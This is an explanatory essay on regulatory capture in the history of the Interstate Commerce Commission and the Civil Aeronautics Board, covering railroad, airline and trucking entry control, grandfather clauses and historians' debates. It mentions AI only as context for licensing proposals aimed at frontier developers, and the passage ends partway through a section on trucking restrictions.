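# Regulatory Capture and the Abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board

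## What were the two commissions, and what is regulatory capture?

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) were US federal agencies that decided which firms could carry goods and passengers between states and what those firms could charge. Congress created the ICC in 1887 to oversee the railroads and added trucks and buses in 1935. It created the CAB in 1938 to do much the same for airlines. Over the decades, both agencies came to shield existing carriers from competition. Congress removed most of their economic powers through statutes passed between 1976 and 1980, then closed the CAB at the end of 1984 and the ICC at the end of 1995.

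What went wrong is usually called regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or another organised group, at the public's expense. Scholars still disagree about how well the term fits.

The two commissions' record now comes up in debates on artificial intelligence because some proposals would have a federal agency license or supervise frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Critics of those proposals cite the ICC and the CAB as evidence that the largest developers would use such an agency against smaller rivals.

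### What each agency controlled

Railroads were the first industry to come under federal regulation, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. They competed hard on long routes, but a farmer on a branch line could often use only one railroad, and large shippers got rebates that small ones did not. Congress responded with the *Interstate Commerce Act*, which required railroads to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them and stick to them. Railroads could not pool their traffic, and they could not charge more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction unless the ICC made an exception.

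The ICC was weak at first. It could investigate a complaint and order a railroad to stop a practice, but it needed a court to enforce the order. It also had no power over who could build a line.

The ICC gained its stronger powers later. Marc Scribner describes them in *Slow Train Coming?* (2013), a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group. In 1906 Congress let the ICC set maximum rates. In 1920 it changed the purpose of railroad regulation from protecting customers against high rates to giving the railroads stable earnings, which Scribner calls a dramatic reversal. In 1935 Congress extended regulation to trucking. The ICC could then decide which companies became motor carriers, what services they offered and what rates they charged, according to the encyclopedia entry *Motor Carrier Act (1935)*.

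The CAB began as the Civil Aeronautics Authority and was renamed later, as Harris notes in *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*. U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) gave it control over routes, fares, mergers and agreements between airlines, and over what the government paid them to carry mail. Both founding statutes excluded transport wholly within one state, except for air mail. Economists later used this exclusion to compare air fares inside and outside federal control.

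All of this is economic regulation, meaning control of entry, routes, prices or mergers, not safety regulation. The 1938 Act put economic matters in one title and the licensing of pilots and aircraft in another. The part of economic regulation that matters most for capture is entry control, a regulator's power to decide which firms may start serving a market.

The table gives the main dates. Those for the railroads up to 1920 follow Scribner.

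| Date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 1887 | Created the ICC and required railroads to publish reasonable rates (Interstate Commerce Act) |
| 1906 | Let the ICC set maximum railroad rates (Hepburn Act) |
| 1920 | Added control of minimum rates, new lines and abandonments, and aimed at steady railroad earnings (Transportation Act) |
| 1935 | Put entry and rates in interstate trucking under the ICC (Motor Carrier Act) |
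| 1938 | Created the agency that became the CAB (Civil Aeronautics Act) |
| 1948 | Gave antitrust immunity to rate bureaus, groups of carriers that set rates jointly (Reed-Bulwinkle Act) |
| 1976 | Gave railroads some freedom over their rates (Railroad Revitalization and Regulatory Reform Act) |
| 1978 | Began to phase out control of airline routes and fares (Airline Deregulation Act) |
| 1980 | Removed most control of trucking (Motor Carrier Act) and of railroads (Staggers Rail Act) |
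| End of 1984 | Closed the CAB |
| End of 1995 | Closed the ICC |

### Why a commission?

Both agencies were independent commissions, meaning that their members served fixed terms and the President could not dismiss them at will. In 1887 Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission five commissioners, whom the President appointed to staggered six-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three could come from one party. The President could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Commissioners could not own railroad stock or bonds or hold any other job.

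Congress reused nearly all of this for the airlines, including the wording on removal. EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic* points out that much else in the 1938 Act came almost verbatim from the railroad law. This borrowing is one reason to study the two agencies together.

The hope was that long-serving specialists from both parties would settle technical disputes on the evidence and not on the President's wishes. Their independence was disputed. Time's *Transport* (1938) described how Senator Pat McCarran wrote his aviation bill to keep the industry out of the President's control, while the administration wanted to keep control because aviation affected national defence. The administration got most of what it wanted, but McCarran secured the limit on the President's power to remove members.

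*R.I.P., ICC*, a 1996 opinion piece in American Heritage, gives a less flattering account. It quotes a historian's view that legislators in 1887 mainly wanted to be rid of the fight between railroads and their customers, and so handed it to a commission and the courts.

The safeguards addressed presidential meddling and commissioners with a financial stake in a carrier. They did not address influence from the carriers themselves, which had good reason to appear before the commissioners in every case that affected their business.

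### One airline's passage through the system

Suppose that in 1939 a new firm, Plains Air, wants to fly passengers between Kansas City and Denver, and that two airlines already serve the route. (The firm, the route and the fares are invented; the rules come from the 1938 Act.)

Plains Air cannot sell a ticket until it holds a certificate "of public convenience and necessity", the licence a carrier needed for each route or service. It applies in writing, and the agency posts a notice. Any interested person may then file a protest. The two incumbents, the firms already licensed and operating in the market, protest at once.

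At the public hearing, the agency must decide whether Plains Air is "fit, willing, and able" to run the service, based on its money, aircraft and staff. It must also decide whether the public convenience and necessity require the service. The incumbents contest this second point, arguing that their own planes fly with empty seats and that a third airline would only spread the same passengers more thinly. Congress did not define necessity, but among the things the agency should treat as being in the public interest it listed "competition to the extent necessary" for the sound development of air transport, a phrase either side can use. If the agency finds no necessity, it must refuse the application, however cheap or well run the newcomer would be.

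Existing airlines did not have to pass that test. An airline that had operated continuously from May 14, 1938 until the new rules took effect could get a certificate by proving only that, unless its service had been inadequate and inefficient. This is a grandfather clause, which exempts existing firms from a requirement imposed on new ones.

Actual cases were similar. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) lists decisions from two weeks that March. Northwest Airlines won a route between Minneapolis–St Paul and Duluth but lost its bids for other routes in Wisconsin, Minnesota and Michigan. The agency denied Condor Air Lines' claim to a grandfather certificate for a route in California.

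If Plains Air wins, its certificate lists the cities it may serve. The airline needs the agency's approval to add a city, abandon the route or transfer the certificate. But Congress barred the agency from using a certificate to restrict how many flights an airline scheduled or what equipment it used, so airlines could compete on service even where they could not compete on price.

Plains Air next files a tariff, a published list of its rates, with a fare of $30 against the incumbents' $40. Once the tariff is in force, Plains Air must charge exactly $30, and an official who knowingly grants a secret discount risks a criminal fine of up to $5,000. The agency can reject the filing if it breaks the rules on form and content, but it cannot suspend the fare, because Congress exempted a carrier's first tariff from suspension. Anyone, including the two incumbents, may still complain, and after a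 hearing the agency may find the fare unreasonable and prescribe a different one. It may also prescribe a minimum fare.

A year later Plains Air wants to cut the fare to $25. It must ordinarily give thirty days' notice, so its rivals can read the new price and object before any passenger pays it. The agency may let the fare take effect, or it may suspend the fare for ninety days while it holds a hearing, and extend the suspension to 180 days in all. After the hearing it may approve the cut or strike it down. It must weigh, among other factors, each carrier's need for enough revenue to provide adequate service under efficient management, and the incumbents will say that no carrier can provide such service at $25. If the agency reaches no decision in time, the fare takes effect about seven months after Plains Air filed it.

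Trucking firms faced much the same system at the ICC. The 1935 law, as quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court, used the same "fit, willing, and able" test. Certificates were for common carriers, which had to serve all customers at published rates. Contract carriers, which hauled for one or a few customers under agreements, needed a permit instead.

### What the incumbents stood to gain

If $30 of the earlier $40 fare covers all the costs of a well-run airline, including a normal return to its investors, the other $10 is regulatory rent. Regulatory rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, earned because regulation limits competition. It does not always become profit. Pilots may bargain for a share of it, or the airline may spend it on extra flights that leave half empty.

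Without entry control the rent would not last, since newcomers would undercut the $40. This is also why an industry may prefer a barrier to a cash subsidy. New firms can usually claim a share of a subsidy, but a barrier keeps them out. Carrigan and Coglianese set out this reasoning in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and credit it to Stigler, the economist who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit.

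### When does protection count as capture?

An airline can collect rent under regulation without having captured its regulator. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss give the most careful definition of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say it occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, whether in the law itself or in how officials apply it. They accept that a labour union or another interest group could do the same.

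Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs an account of the public interest specific enough that an opponent could prove it wrong. They also need to show that policy shifted away from that interest, and that the industry pushed for the shift effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The requirement of intent is contentious because intent is hard to document. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real cases, but they think wrongly finding capture is the more common mistake. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation moves income from someone to someone else. A researcher who looks for winners will therefore always find some. That seems right, so high fares alone are not enough to establish whether the CAB was captured.

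The definition also separates capture from corruption in the ordinary sense, where an official sells a decision for private gain. Capture can happen through lawful means such as campaign contributions, well-prepared testimony and years of friendly contact, and a bribe is not capture unless it consistently redirects policy. In 1910, for example, Congress set up a special Commerce Court to review the ICC's rulings, then abolished it in 1913 after a bribery scandal involving one of its judges, as Scribner recounts. The scandal is evidence about that judge, but it does not show that the railroads controlled the ICC.

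Honest error is harder to tell apart from capture, since the harm to the public can look the same. It helps to ask whether the industry wanted the result. After 1922, by Scribner's account, the ICC regularly refused to let railroads lower their rates when their returns fell below the 6 per cent that Congress had set as fair. This hurt both shippers, who paid more, and the railroads, which needed lower rates to compete with trucks. When a policy hurts the regulated firms over their objections, capture is an unlikely cause, at least capture by those firms. A bad formula in the statute better explains the ICC's refusals.

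A law can also protect incumbents from the day it takes effect. When the agency gave existing airlines their certificates in 1938, it was obeying Congress, and nobody had to pressure the commissioners. Whether this counts as capture depends on the definition used. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could infer the public interest from the statutes that Congress passes, the President signs and the courts uphold. By that standard, an agency that faithfully carries out a protective law is not captured. But the definition he wrote with Moss covers regulation "in law or application", so an industry could capture the statute itself. The evidence for that would have to come from the lobbying before the vote. Judging whether the ICC and the CAB were captured therefore requires asking who wanted each law as well as how the commissioners used it.

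Carpenter and Moss think the CAB's control of airline entry is probably the American case closest to full proof of capture, though even here they doubt that the evidence shows how pervasive the capture was. They also insist that capture comes in degrees. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. In the conclusion to the same book, they reject the older view that powerful incumbents always obtain barriers to entry and defeat the public interest. The examples of the ICC and the CAB did a great deal to make that view popular, which is a reason to be careful when generalising from them.

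### Restricting rivals and weakening rules

Plains Air's troubles illustrate anticompetitive capture, in which firms use regulation to restrict their rivals. The incumbents in such a case want an active regulator that holds hearings, refuses certificates and suspends price cuts, and they will defend it in Congress if someone proposes to close it.

In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms want the regulator to write looser rules, inspect less often or overlook violations. Carpenter and Moss mention the accusation, common after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, that the federal office in charge of offshore drilling had served as a rubber stamp for BP. They treat it as plausible but unproven. If the accusation is true, the victims were people exposed to a danger that the rules should have reduced, and would-be competitors need not have been harmed.

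A single rule can serve both purposes. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a grandfather clause raises new entrants' relative costs. If the clause exempts older firms from a safety standard, it also leaves their hazards in place.

The two kinds of capture call for different remedies. Abolishing entry control ends the protection it gives incumbents, which is broadly what Congress did in transport. Where firms have weakened a safety rule, abolishing it would give them the rest of what they wanted, so the sensible response is to strengthen or replace the regulator.

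## Was the Interstate Commerce Commission created to help the railroads?

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 seems to have been a bargain from which some shippers and some railroads both expected to gain. The agency it created, the ICC, then spent much of its first thirty years in conflict with the railroads. Historians have credited the act to farmers, New York merchants, Pennsylvania oil producers and the railroads themselves. If the railroads wanted the law and shaped it to suit themselves, the ICC was captured from the start, but the evidence fits that account less well.

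### Why railroad rates caused so much anger

A railroad spends most of its money on land, track, bridges and stations before it carries anything. Adding a carload to a train that is already running costs very little. Two railroads competing for the same freight will therefore each accept nearly any rate above that small extra cost, even one that covers almost none of the track's cost. Neither can move its track elsewhere, so the price-cutting can continue until one of them is bankrupt.

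The railroads tried to stop these rate wars with pools, which were agreements to divide traffic or revenue in fixed shares so that no member gained by undercutting the others. Courts would not enforce the agreements, and members cheated by giving secret discounts. According to *With Iron Interlaced*, Strub's student paper surveying historians' accounts, overbuilding in the early 1880s strained the pools until they began to break down. The New York Central then started a rate war that had pushed rates down 20 per cent by 1886.

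Railroads tried to make up for low earnings on competitive routes by charging more where they had no competition. Several lines ran between Chicago and the Atlantic ports, but a town along the way usually had only one. Giocoli (2015) explains in *When Law and Economics Was a Dangerous Subject* that a railroad would sometimes charge more in total for a short trip than for a longer one that covered the same track and continued farther. A farmer halfway between Chicago and New York could therefore pay more to ship grain to New York than a shipper in Chicago did.

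The economist Arthur Twining Hadley argued in 1885 that even this farmer benefited. Suppose a line costs $100,000 a year to maintain and finance (the figures are invented). Local customers can pay at most $80,000 of that. Through traffic brings in $30,000 more than it costs to carry, at the low rates competition allows. If the railroad had to give up the through traffic, it could not cover its costs and the farmer would lose his railroad.

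The argument is sound, but it justifies high local rates only where the railroad's total revenue covers no more than its total costs and a normal return. Giocoli, who thinks Hadley was right, accepts that comparing total revenue with total cost is the proper test of monopoly, but shippers in a town with one railroad had little means of making that comparison.

### What Congress put in the Act

The states regulated railroads before the federal government did. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) recounts that Illinois was the first state to set up a permanent agency for economic regulation. The Supreme Court upheld state regulation in 1877, but in October 1886 it ruled in *Wabash* that a state could not regulate the rate for any part of a shipment that crossed state lines, which put much of the traffic that people complained about beyond the states' reach.

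Two bills were already before Congress. A House bill by John Reagan of Texas banned pools, rebates and higher charges for shorter hauls, and left enforcement to the courts. Senator Shelby Cullom's bill was looser on short hauls, did not mention pools and created a commission. Cullom's Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce had reported in January 1886 that publicity was the best remedy for unjust discrimination. The final Act combined Reagan's prohibitions with Cullom's commission.

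| Clause of the 1887 Act | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|
| Rates must be reasonable and just | Shippers, though Congress gave the ICC no clear power to set a rate |
| No rebates and no undue preference for any customer, place or type of traffic | Small shippers competing with large ones, and railroads that disliked giving large customers discounts |
| No higher charge for a shorter haul than for a longer one over the same line, in similar circumstances | Shippers in towns with one railroad, and possibly some railroads |
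| No pooling | Shippers on routes with several railroads |
| Railroads must publish their rates and keep to them | Small shippers, and railroads that wanted their rivals to stop cutting rates in secret |

Several clauses could serve both sides, which is one reason the argument over the Act's purpose has lasted so long. The ban on pooling is the exception, because it took away the railroads' main defence against rate wars. Anyone who argues that the railroads controlled the legislation has to explain why they let the ban through.

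### The case that shippers wanted protection

The older view is that farmers and other shippers demanded the law and Congress responded. Kanazawa and Noll found good evidence of this demand in Illinois, where people voted separately on the railroad provisions of a new state constitution in 1870. Rural communities overwhelmingly favoured regulation, however many railroads served them. Support was weaker in counties with no railroad, where some voters apparently feared that regulation would discourage anyone from building one.

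That vote was on a state constitution, seventeen years before the federal Act. For the federal campaign, Strub cites the historian Edward Purcell, who traced Reagan's first bill, in 1878, to independent oil producers angry about the rebates railroads gave Standard Oil. These producers were also shippers, but they were businessmen competing with Standard Oil, and the farmers' movement was only part of the pressure on Congress.

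Rates after 1887 also support this view. Short-haul rates fell, and even scholars who think the railroads benefited generally accept that they did, according to *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987).

### The case that railroads wanted a cartel

Two books published in 1965 reversed the older view. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* that railroad leaders had sought federal regulation because their private agreements kept failing. The economist Paul MacAvoy studied the lines between Chicago and the East Coast and argued that the ICC had helped them keep their rates up. On this account, a government agency could punish a railroad that cheated, which a pool could not do.

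By the mid-1880s, Strub writes, many railroad executives conceded that regulation was inevitable and that they had better shape it to their own interest. Long-haul rates also rose and became steadier after the Act, as one would expect if the ICC was helping the railroads maintain a cartel.

But accepting a law that is going to pass anyway is different from causing it to pass. The rise in long-haul rates also has other possible explanations. Gilligan and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Ulen's point that strong and steady demand for freight in those years would have made private cartels easier to hold together without federal help. Another economist, Richard Zerbe, questioned the statistics.

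### The case for a bargain

Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1989) argued in *Regulation and the Theory of Legislative Choice* that both accounts are wrong to treat shippers as one group and railroads as another. Shippers on competitive long routes already had low rates and little to gain from a rule about short hauls. Short-haul shippers were strongly represented in the House and the railroads in the Senate, so neither group could pass a bill alone.

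In their 1987 paper, they worked out how the short-haul rule could have helped both short-haul shippers and railroads. Suppose, again with invented figures, that four railroads compete to carry grain from Chicago to New York at $50 a carload. Each also serves its own towns along the way, where it has no competitor and charges $70 for the shorter trip to New York. The rule forces each railroad to lower its town rate, raise its Chicago rate, or do both, so that the town rate is no higher than the Chicago rate.

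Once the two rates move together, every dollar a railroad cuts from the Chicago rate also comes off its rate in the towns. Cutting the Chicago rate then costs all four railroads more, and the common rate might settle at $58 without any agreement among them. At that rate, the towns would pay less than before and Chicago shippers would pay more. The railroads would gain overall if they earned more in Chicago than they lost in the towns.

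The result depends on how hard the railroads compete. If each believes its own shipments don't affect the Chicago rate, that rate stays at $50 and only the towns' rate adjusts. The railroads then lose money, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether the rule helped them.

Gilligan and colleagues therefore turned to share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect. They used monthly returns from 1884 to 1888 for five regional groups of railroads and for a group of coal-mining companies, which represented short-haul shippers. After allowing for the general market and business conditions, they looked for unusual gains in October and November 1886, when the *Wabash* ruling made a federal law more likely, and in April and May 1887, when the ICC began work.

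Over the two periods combined, all six groups gained, the coal companies by 15.8 per cent and the railroad groups by between 2.3 and 13.1 per cent. The gain was statistically significant only for coal and two of the railroad groups. Among the railroad groups, the southern railroads gained most, although their pool was already the most successful in the country. This did not fit the cartel account, because if the Act had worked by strengthening weak cartels, railroads in the regions with the most rate wars should have gained most. Gains were generally larger where railroads earned a higher return on their capital, which the researchers took as a sign of local monopoly.

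The evidence has weaknesses. Five groups are very few for comparing one kind of railroad with another. The *Wabash* ruling also freed railroads from state control of interstate rates, so investors may have been welcoming that rather than the prospect of a federal law. The coal companies are also an imperfect stand-in for farmers because, as Strub notes, railroads owned or controlled many of the companies by 1905.

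Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast (1990) retreated on one point in a later version of the paper, published under the same title. They reported that the ICC's early rulings on short hauls had reduced some of the railroads' gains, in a way that did not fit the idea that the short-haul rule was an important part of early regulation. They still concluded that several interests had shared in the benefits, and that broader conclusion is more secure than the mechanism they proposed for it.

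Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, objected that the bargain had less to do with railroad rates than with general politics. They examined the House votes on railroad regulation from 1878 to 1887. In the most important vote, in July 1886, members preferred Reagan's bill to Cullom's by 134 to 104. Members from the former Confederate states backed Reagan's bill 57 to 4, but only 5 per cent of voting New Englanders did.

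They then tried to predict each member's vote. Measures of a district's railroad and farming interests correctly predicted 81 per cent of the votes. A rating based on how the member voted on all issues correctly predicted 92 per cent, and adding the economic measures raised the figure only to 96. Members who wanted to regulate railroads also tended to oppose the gold standard and distrust large corporations in general.

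Support for the stricter bill came mainly from the railroads' political opponents, which counts heavily against the idea that the railroads were in control. Economic interests could still have played a part, since a poor farming region has its own reasons to distrust eastern business. Poole and Rosenthal also doubt that *Wabash* broke a deadlock, and they quote Kolko's own view that by then both chambers were determined to pass something.

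### What the railroads made of the ICC

An industry can also capture an agency that it did not ask for. The ICC's first decisions were mixed. The Railway Age reported that in April 1887 the commission suspended the short-haul rule for the transcontinental railways but rejected other petitions and severely admonished the railroads. According to Strub, that June it left railroads considerable freedom to decide whether the rule applied to them.

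The courts soon weakened the ICC. In 1889 a federal court in Kentucky held, in *Kentucky & I. Bridge Co. v. Louisville & N. R. Co.*, that the commission had only administrative powers, not judicial ones. A court asked to enforce one of the commission's orders could therefore reconsider the whole matter.

In December 1892, Richard Olney wrote the most famous letter in the literature on capture. Olney was a Boston lawyer with railroad clients, and became US Attorney General the following March. He was writing to Charles Perkins, president of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, who was interested in having the ICC abolished. Olney advised him to make use of the agency instead. He explained that the courts had left its supervision almost entirely nominal, yet its existence satisfied the public demand for regulation, and that it would lean more towards the railroads' point of view as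 it grew older.

The letter proves that a well-connected railroad lawyer thought capture was possible and recommended it to a client. It does not prove that other railroads followed his advice or that any commissioner cooperated, and a letter from 1892 cannot show why Congress passed a law in 1887. If anything, Perkins's wish to be rid of the ICC counts against the theory that railroads had wanted it. Olney also valued the agency because it was weak, which is closer to corrosive capture than to a government-run cartel.

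The railroads' behaviour in court is better evidence than one man's advice, because it covers many companies over many years. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the ICC had no power to set future rates. In the *Alabama Midland* case the same year, it held that competition at the more distant point could make the circumstances of the long and short hauls different. Such competition was the usual reason for the low long-haul rate, so the short-haul rule lost most of its force. Giocoli reports a count by Hugo Meyer, an economist who defended the railroads, in which railroads won 32 of the 35 federal court disputes over ICC rate orders they had disobeyed. Railroads would have had little reason to fight so many orders from an agency they controlled.

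The ICC also withheld its support for legalizing pools, which the railroads badly wanted. While Congress was considering a bill to do so, the Railroad Gazette of May 28, 1897 printed what appears to be the ICC's statement that it would oppose any such bill until Congress gave it the power it needed to carry out the 1887 Act.

The railroads had more success with Congress. The Elkins Act of 1903 banned rebates, which had been costing them revenue, and dropped prison sentences. According to Strub, a Pennsylvania Railroad man wrote the bill. This is probably the strongest evidence for Kolko's view, although small shippers also wanted rebates to end.

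With the Hepburn Act of 1906 and the Mann-Elkins Act of 1910, Congress instead gave more to shippers than to the railroads. The Hepburn Act let the ICC set a maximum rate after a shipper complained, a power the railroads had spent years fighting in the courts. Strub reports that 484 of the 675 business groups at hearings in October 1905 wanted a stronger ICC. The Mann-Elkins Act let the agency suspend a proposed rate increase before it took effect, made the railroad prove that the increase was justified, and restored the short-haul rule.

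### Did the ICC starve the railroads?

The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the ICC favoured shippers far too much. In his view, it held rates down while wages and prices rose, so railroads could not attract the investment they needed for track and equipment. In 1911 it refused general rate increases to the eastern and western railroads. When the eastern lines asked for 5 per cent more, its first ruling, in 1914, granted only part of the request. Martin blamed these rulings for the poor state of the railroads by 1917, when the federal government took them over to deal with wartime congestion.

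How much of the damage the ICC caused is debatable, since the war itself put an enormous load on the network. But even if Martin exaggerated the harm, the capture account fails for these years, because the railroads asked for higher rates and the ICC sided with the shippers who opposed them. One could call that capture by shippers, but only if the low rates harmed the public as well as the railroads' owners, which is the hardest part of Martin's case to prove.

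### The 1920 Act

The government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920 under the Transportation Act, which made steady railroad earnings a goal of the ICC. With its new power to set minimum rates, the ICC could stop a strong railroad from undercutting a weak one. It could also approve pools, which Congress had banned outright in 1887.

The Act also gave the ICC control of entry. To build a new line, a railroad now needed a certificate of public convenience and necessity, as Plains Air would for its route in 1939. This requirement protected every existing railroad from new competitors. But a railroad also needed the agency's permission to abandon an old line, which could be a heavy burden when the line was losing money.

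## How did the Interstate Commerce Commission limit competition in trucking?

The ICC limited competition in trucking by refusing certificates to newcomers whenever existing carriers could handle the freight, and by letting those carriers agree on their rates. Congress gave the commission control of the industry in the Motor Carrier Act of 1935. The railroads had wanted such a law for a decade because anyone who bought a truck could compete with them, while building a rival railroad had required a certificate since 1920.

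### Who wanted the 1935 Act?

The legal historian Ernst (2019) recounts in *Motor Carrier Regulation and the Law, 1920-1955* that the states had registered 1 million trucks by 1920 and 3.7 million by 1929. These trucks took the railroads' best business, manufactured goods, and left them with bulk freight such as grain and minerals, which railroads carried at much lower rates. In a staff study of trucking regulation, GAO (1978), the audit office of Congress, described how truckers matched the railroads' high rates on manufactured goods and won the traffic with faster, door-to-door service.

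Most states already required truckers to hold certificates. In 1925, however, the Supreme Court ruled that only the federal government could regulate interstate commerce, which left truckers who crossed state lines unregulated. The railroads began to lobby for a federal law, but Congress rejected 37 bills over the next ten years.

After its first study, the ICC recommended regulating buses but saw no need to regulate trucks. Its second study, finished in 1932, described thousands of small operators who were short of money, drove long hours in unsafe vehicles and often did not know their own costs. The ICC also concluded that regulation would make competition between trucks and railroads more equal, though it could not tell whether trucks or the Depression had harmed the railroads more. Joseph Eastman, an ICC commissioner whom President Roosevelt had made Federal Coordinator of Transportation,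 agreed and drafted the bill to regulate trucking.

Truckers opposed federal regulation until the mid-1930s. The economist Thomas Gale Moore, in *Unfinished Business in Motor Carrier Deregulation*, traces their change of mind to the National Industrial Recovery Act, which had let the industry write its own rules against competition. When the Supreme Court struck down that law, the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, began to support a federal statute. Some large truckers, bus operators and shippers joined the campaign. The large truckers had an obvious reason to want less competition, since 82 per cent of trucking firms had a single employee and new ones appeared all the time.

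Truckers still feared that the ICC would favour the railroads. According to Ernst, they supported Eastman's bill only after winning a separate Bureau of Motor Carriers, with staff from the trucking industry and the state commissions. But the bureau's director was a career ICC official with a railroad background, and the commission itself issued all the orders.

Supporters of the Act argued that trucking suffered from destructive competition, in which firms cut rates until everyone loses money and service deteriorates. In *Regulatory Reform and the Trucking Industry*, Breen (1982), an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, explains that this argument is weak because losses persist only if firms have high fixed costs, cannot withdraw their investment, and face a long decline in demand. Railroads came close to meeting those conditions, but truckers used public roads and could sell their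 trucks or drive them somewhere busier.

Unsafe trucks and exhausted drivers were a real problem, but safety rules, which the Act also contained, could have dealt with them. The Act's sponsors were open about also wanting to protect the railroads. According to *Antitrust Issues In The Motor Transportation Industry*, Eastman's reports gave this as one of the main reasons for the new policy. That is better evidence of industry influence on a statute than anything historians have found for the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887.

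### Sorting the existing truckers

The Act promised a certificate or permit to every carrier in genuine operation before June 1, 1935. About 89,000 truckers applied under this grandfather clause, and the ICC granted fewer than a third of the applications, according to Moore. (GAO puts the number of applications at "more than 85,000".)

Applicants had to document their earlier service in detail. This must have been hardest for one-truck operators, since ICC investigators had complained that these operators kept poor records. The grandfather clause mainly protected existing airlines at the CAB, but in trucking it also gave the ICC a chance to reduce the number of existing firms before it considered any new ones.

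Truckers who received certificates could do only what they had done before, so the certificates listed particular goods, places, routes and even directions of travel. The ICC could also narrow a certificate later. *Regulation of the Truckers, by the Truckers, for the Truckers*, a hostile account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites Crescent Express Lines, a passenger carrier that in 1938 won the right to run between New York City and Woodbourne, New York. More than three years later, the ICC restricted it to unscheduled, door-to-door trips with no more than six passengers.

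### What a newcomer had to prove

Like Plains Air, a new trucker had to meet two requirements, fitness and "public convenience and necessity". Fitness was seldom the main obstacle. The ICC set out a test for public convenience and necessity in a 1936 case about Pan-American Bus Lines, and Breen breaks that test into parts.

1. The new service had to answer a public need. Applicants usually brought shippers to testify that they would use it.
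2. Existing service had to be inadequate. Any interested carrier could protest that it was already able to carry the goods.
3. The new service must not harm existing carriers. A newcomer that won customers from them would obviously do some harm, so a good reason to expect success could count against the application.

The applicant carried the burden of proof throughout. GAO found the same imbalance in applications for temporary authority. The applicant had to prove existing service was inadequate, but the protesting carriers did not have to prove they could meet the shippers' needs. Some carriers opposed every application with a standard form that did not mention the shippers. An application for permanent authority took one to two years.

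The ICC also historically refused to consider a lower price as a reason to let a new carrier in. In 1969, when J.H. Rose Truck Line applied for new authority, the commission held that shippers' dissatisfaction with existing carriers and preference for Rose's better rates and through service were not sufficient grounds to grant it.

The courts could be stricter than the ICC. In 1945 they sided with Inland Motor Freight, which had challenged a certificate the ICC had granted to a trucker named John Tocco. Tocco had provided the service for seven and a half years, and shippers had testified that they needed it.

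Defenders of the system said that carriers deserved protection in return for their obligation to serve the public. The ICC took this view in many decisions, saying that existing carriers were entitled to all the traffic they could handle "adequately, efficiently, and economically". It softened its position in the 1970s, saying in a 1976 decision that adequate existing service was only one factor and might not be the most important one.

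### Why did most applications succeed?

The ICC approved about 80 per cent of applications for new or extended authority. Its chairman told President Ford in 1975 that trucking had 17,000 competitors and that more than 500 new carriers entered each year. These figures make the system sound fairly open.

According to Reason, the authority that truckers could get from the Commission was typically narrow. The Rose case, for example, concerned the right to haul blowers, blower parts and related supplies between Roselle, Illinois, and places in 22 other states. A carrier could collect several such approvals without threatening any competitor's main business.

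Most approvals also seem to have gone to firms that were already in the industry. The ICC received 6,746 applications in fiscal 1976, according to Moore. If it approved 80 per cent of them and about 500 new carriers entered, only about one approval in eleven created a new competitor. (The two figures come from slightly different years, so this is a rough estimate.)

The approval rate also leaves out truckers who did not apply. Applications more than tripled, to 22,235, by fiscal 1980 as the ICC relaxed its policy, which suggests that many truckers had been staying away. GAO observed that carriers usually protested when someone sought authority that competed with theirs, so a sensible applicant would ask for something no incumbent cared enough to contest. It is unclear how many of the approvals were uncontested. Even the American Trucking Associations admitted that the only sure way into a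 market was to buy an existing carrier's certificate, and those certificates sold for large sums.

Drivers without a certificate could work for someone who had one. Wyckoff's *The U.S. Owner-Operator Trucker* reports that about 100,000 owner-operators, drivers who owned their trucks, worked without ICC authority in the 1970s. Some hauled exempt goods. Others leased themselves and their trucks to a certificated carrier, which typically kept about 25 per cent of the revenue. Part of that share paid for finding customers and arranging permits, but part seems to have been a charge for using the carrier's certificate. The ICC controlled how many firms could sell regulated haulage but let each firm run as many trucks as it liked.

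### Detours and empty trucks

The restrictions on certificates could make trucking wasteful. If a carrier with the right to haul goods from city A to city B bought another carrier's right to haul them from B to C, it could carry goods from A to C only by going through B, even if a direct road was much shorter. Moore reports that some trucks went hundreds of miles out of their way. A carrier authorized to haul only tiles from one city to another might have nothing it could legally carry on the return trip.

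Incumbents benefited because a firm with such a certificate was a weak competitor outside its own line of work. Sequin's 1962 thesis on new-car haulage, *The Transportation of New Motor Vehicles*, concluded that the ICC had helped carriers set up "a host of petty monopolies" and then neglected to make them provide efficient service at reasonable rates.

The ICC also stopped companies without certificates from filling their trucks on return trips. A manufacturer could carry its own goods without a certificate but could not carry another firm's goods for pay, even if both firms belonged to the same parent company. It could lease a truck and driver to a certificated carrier, but only for at least thirty days, which ruled out a lease for a single return trip.

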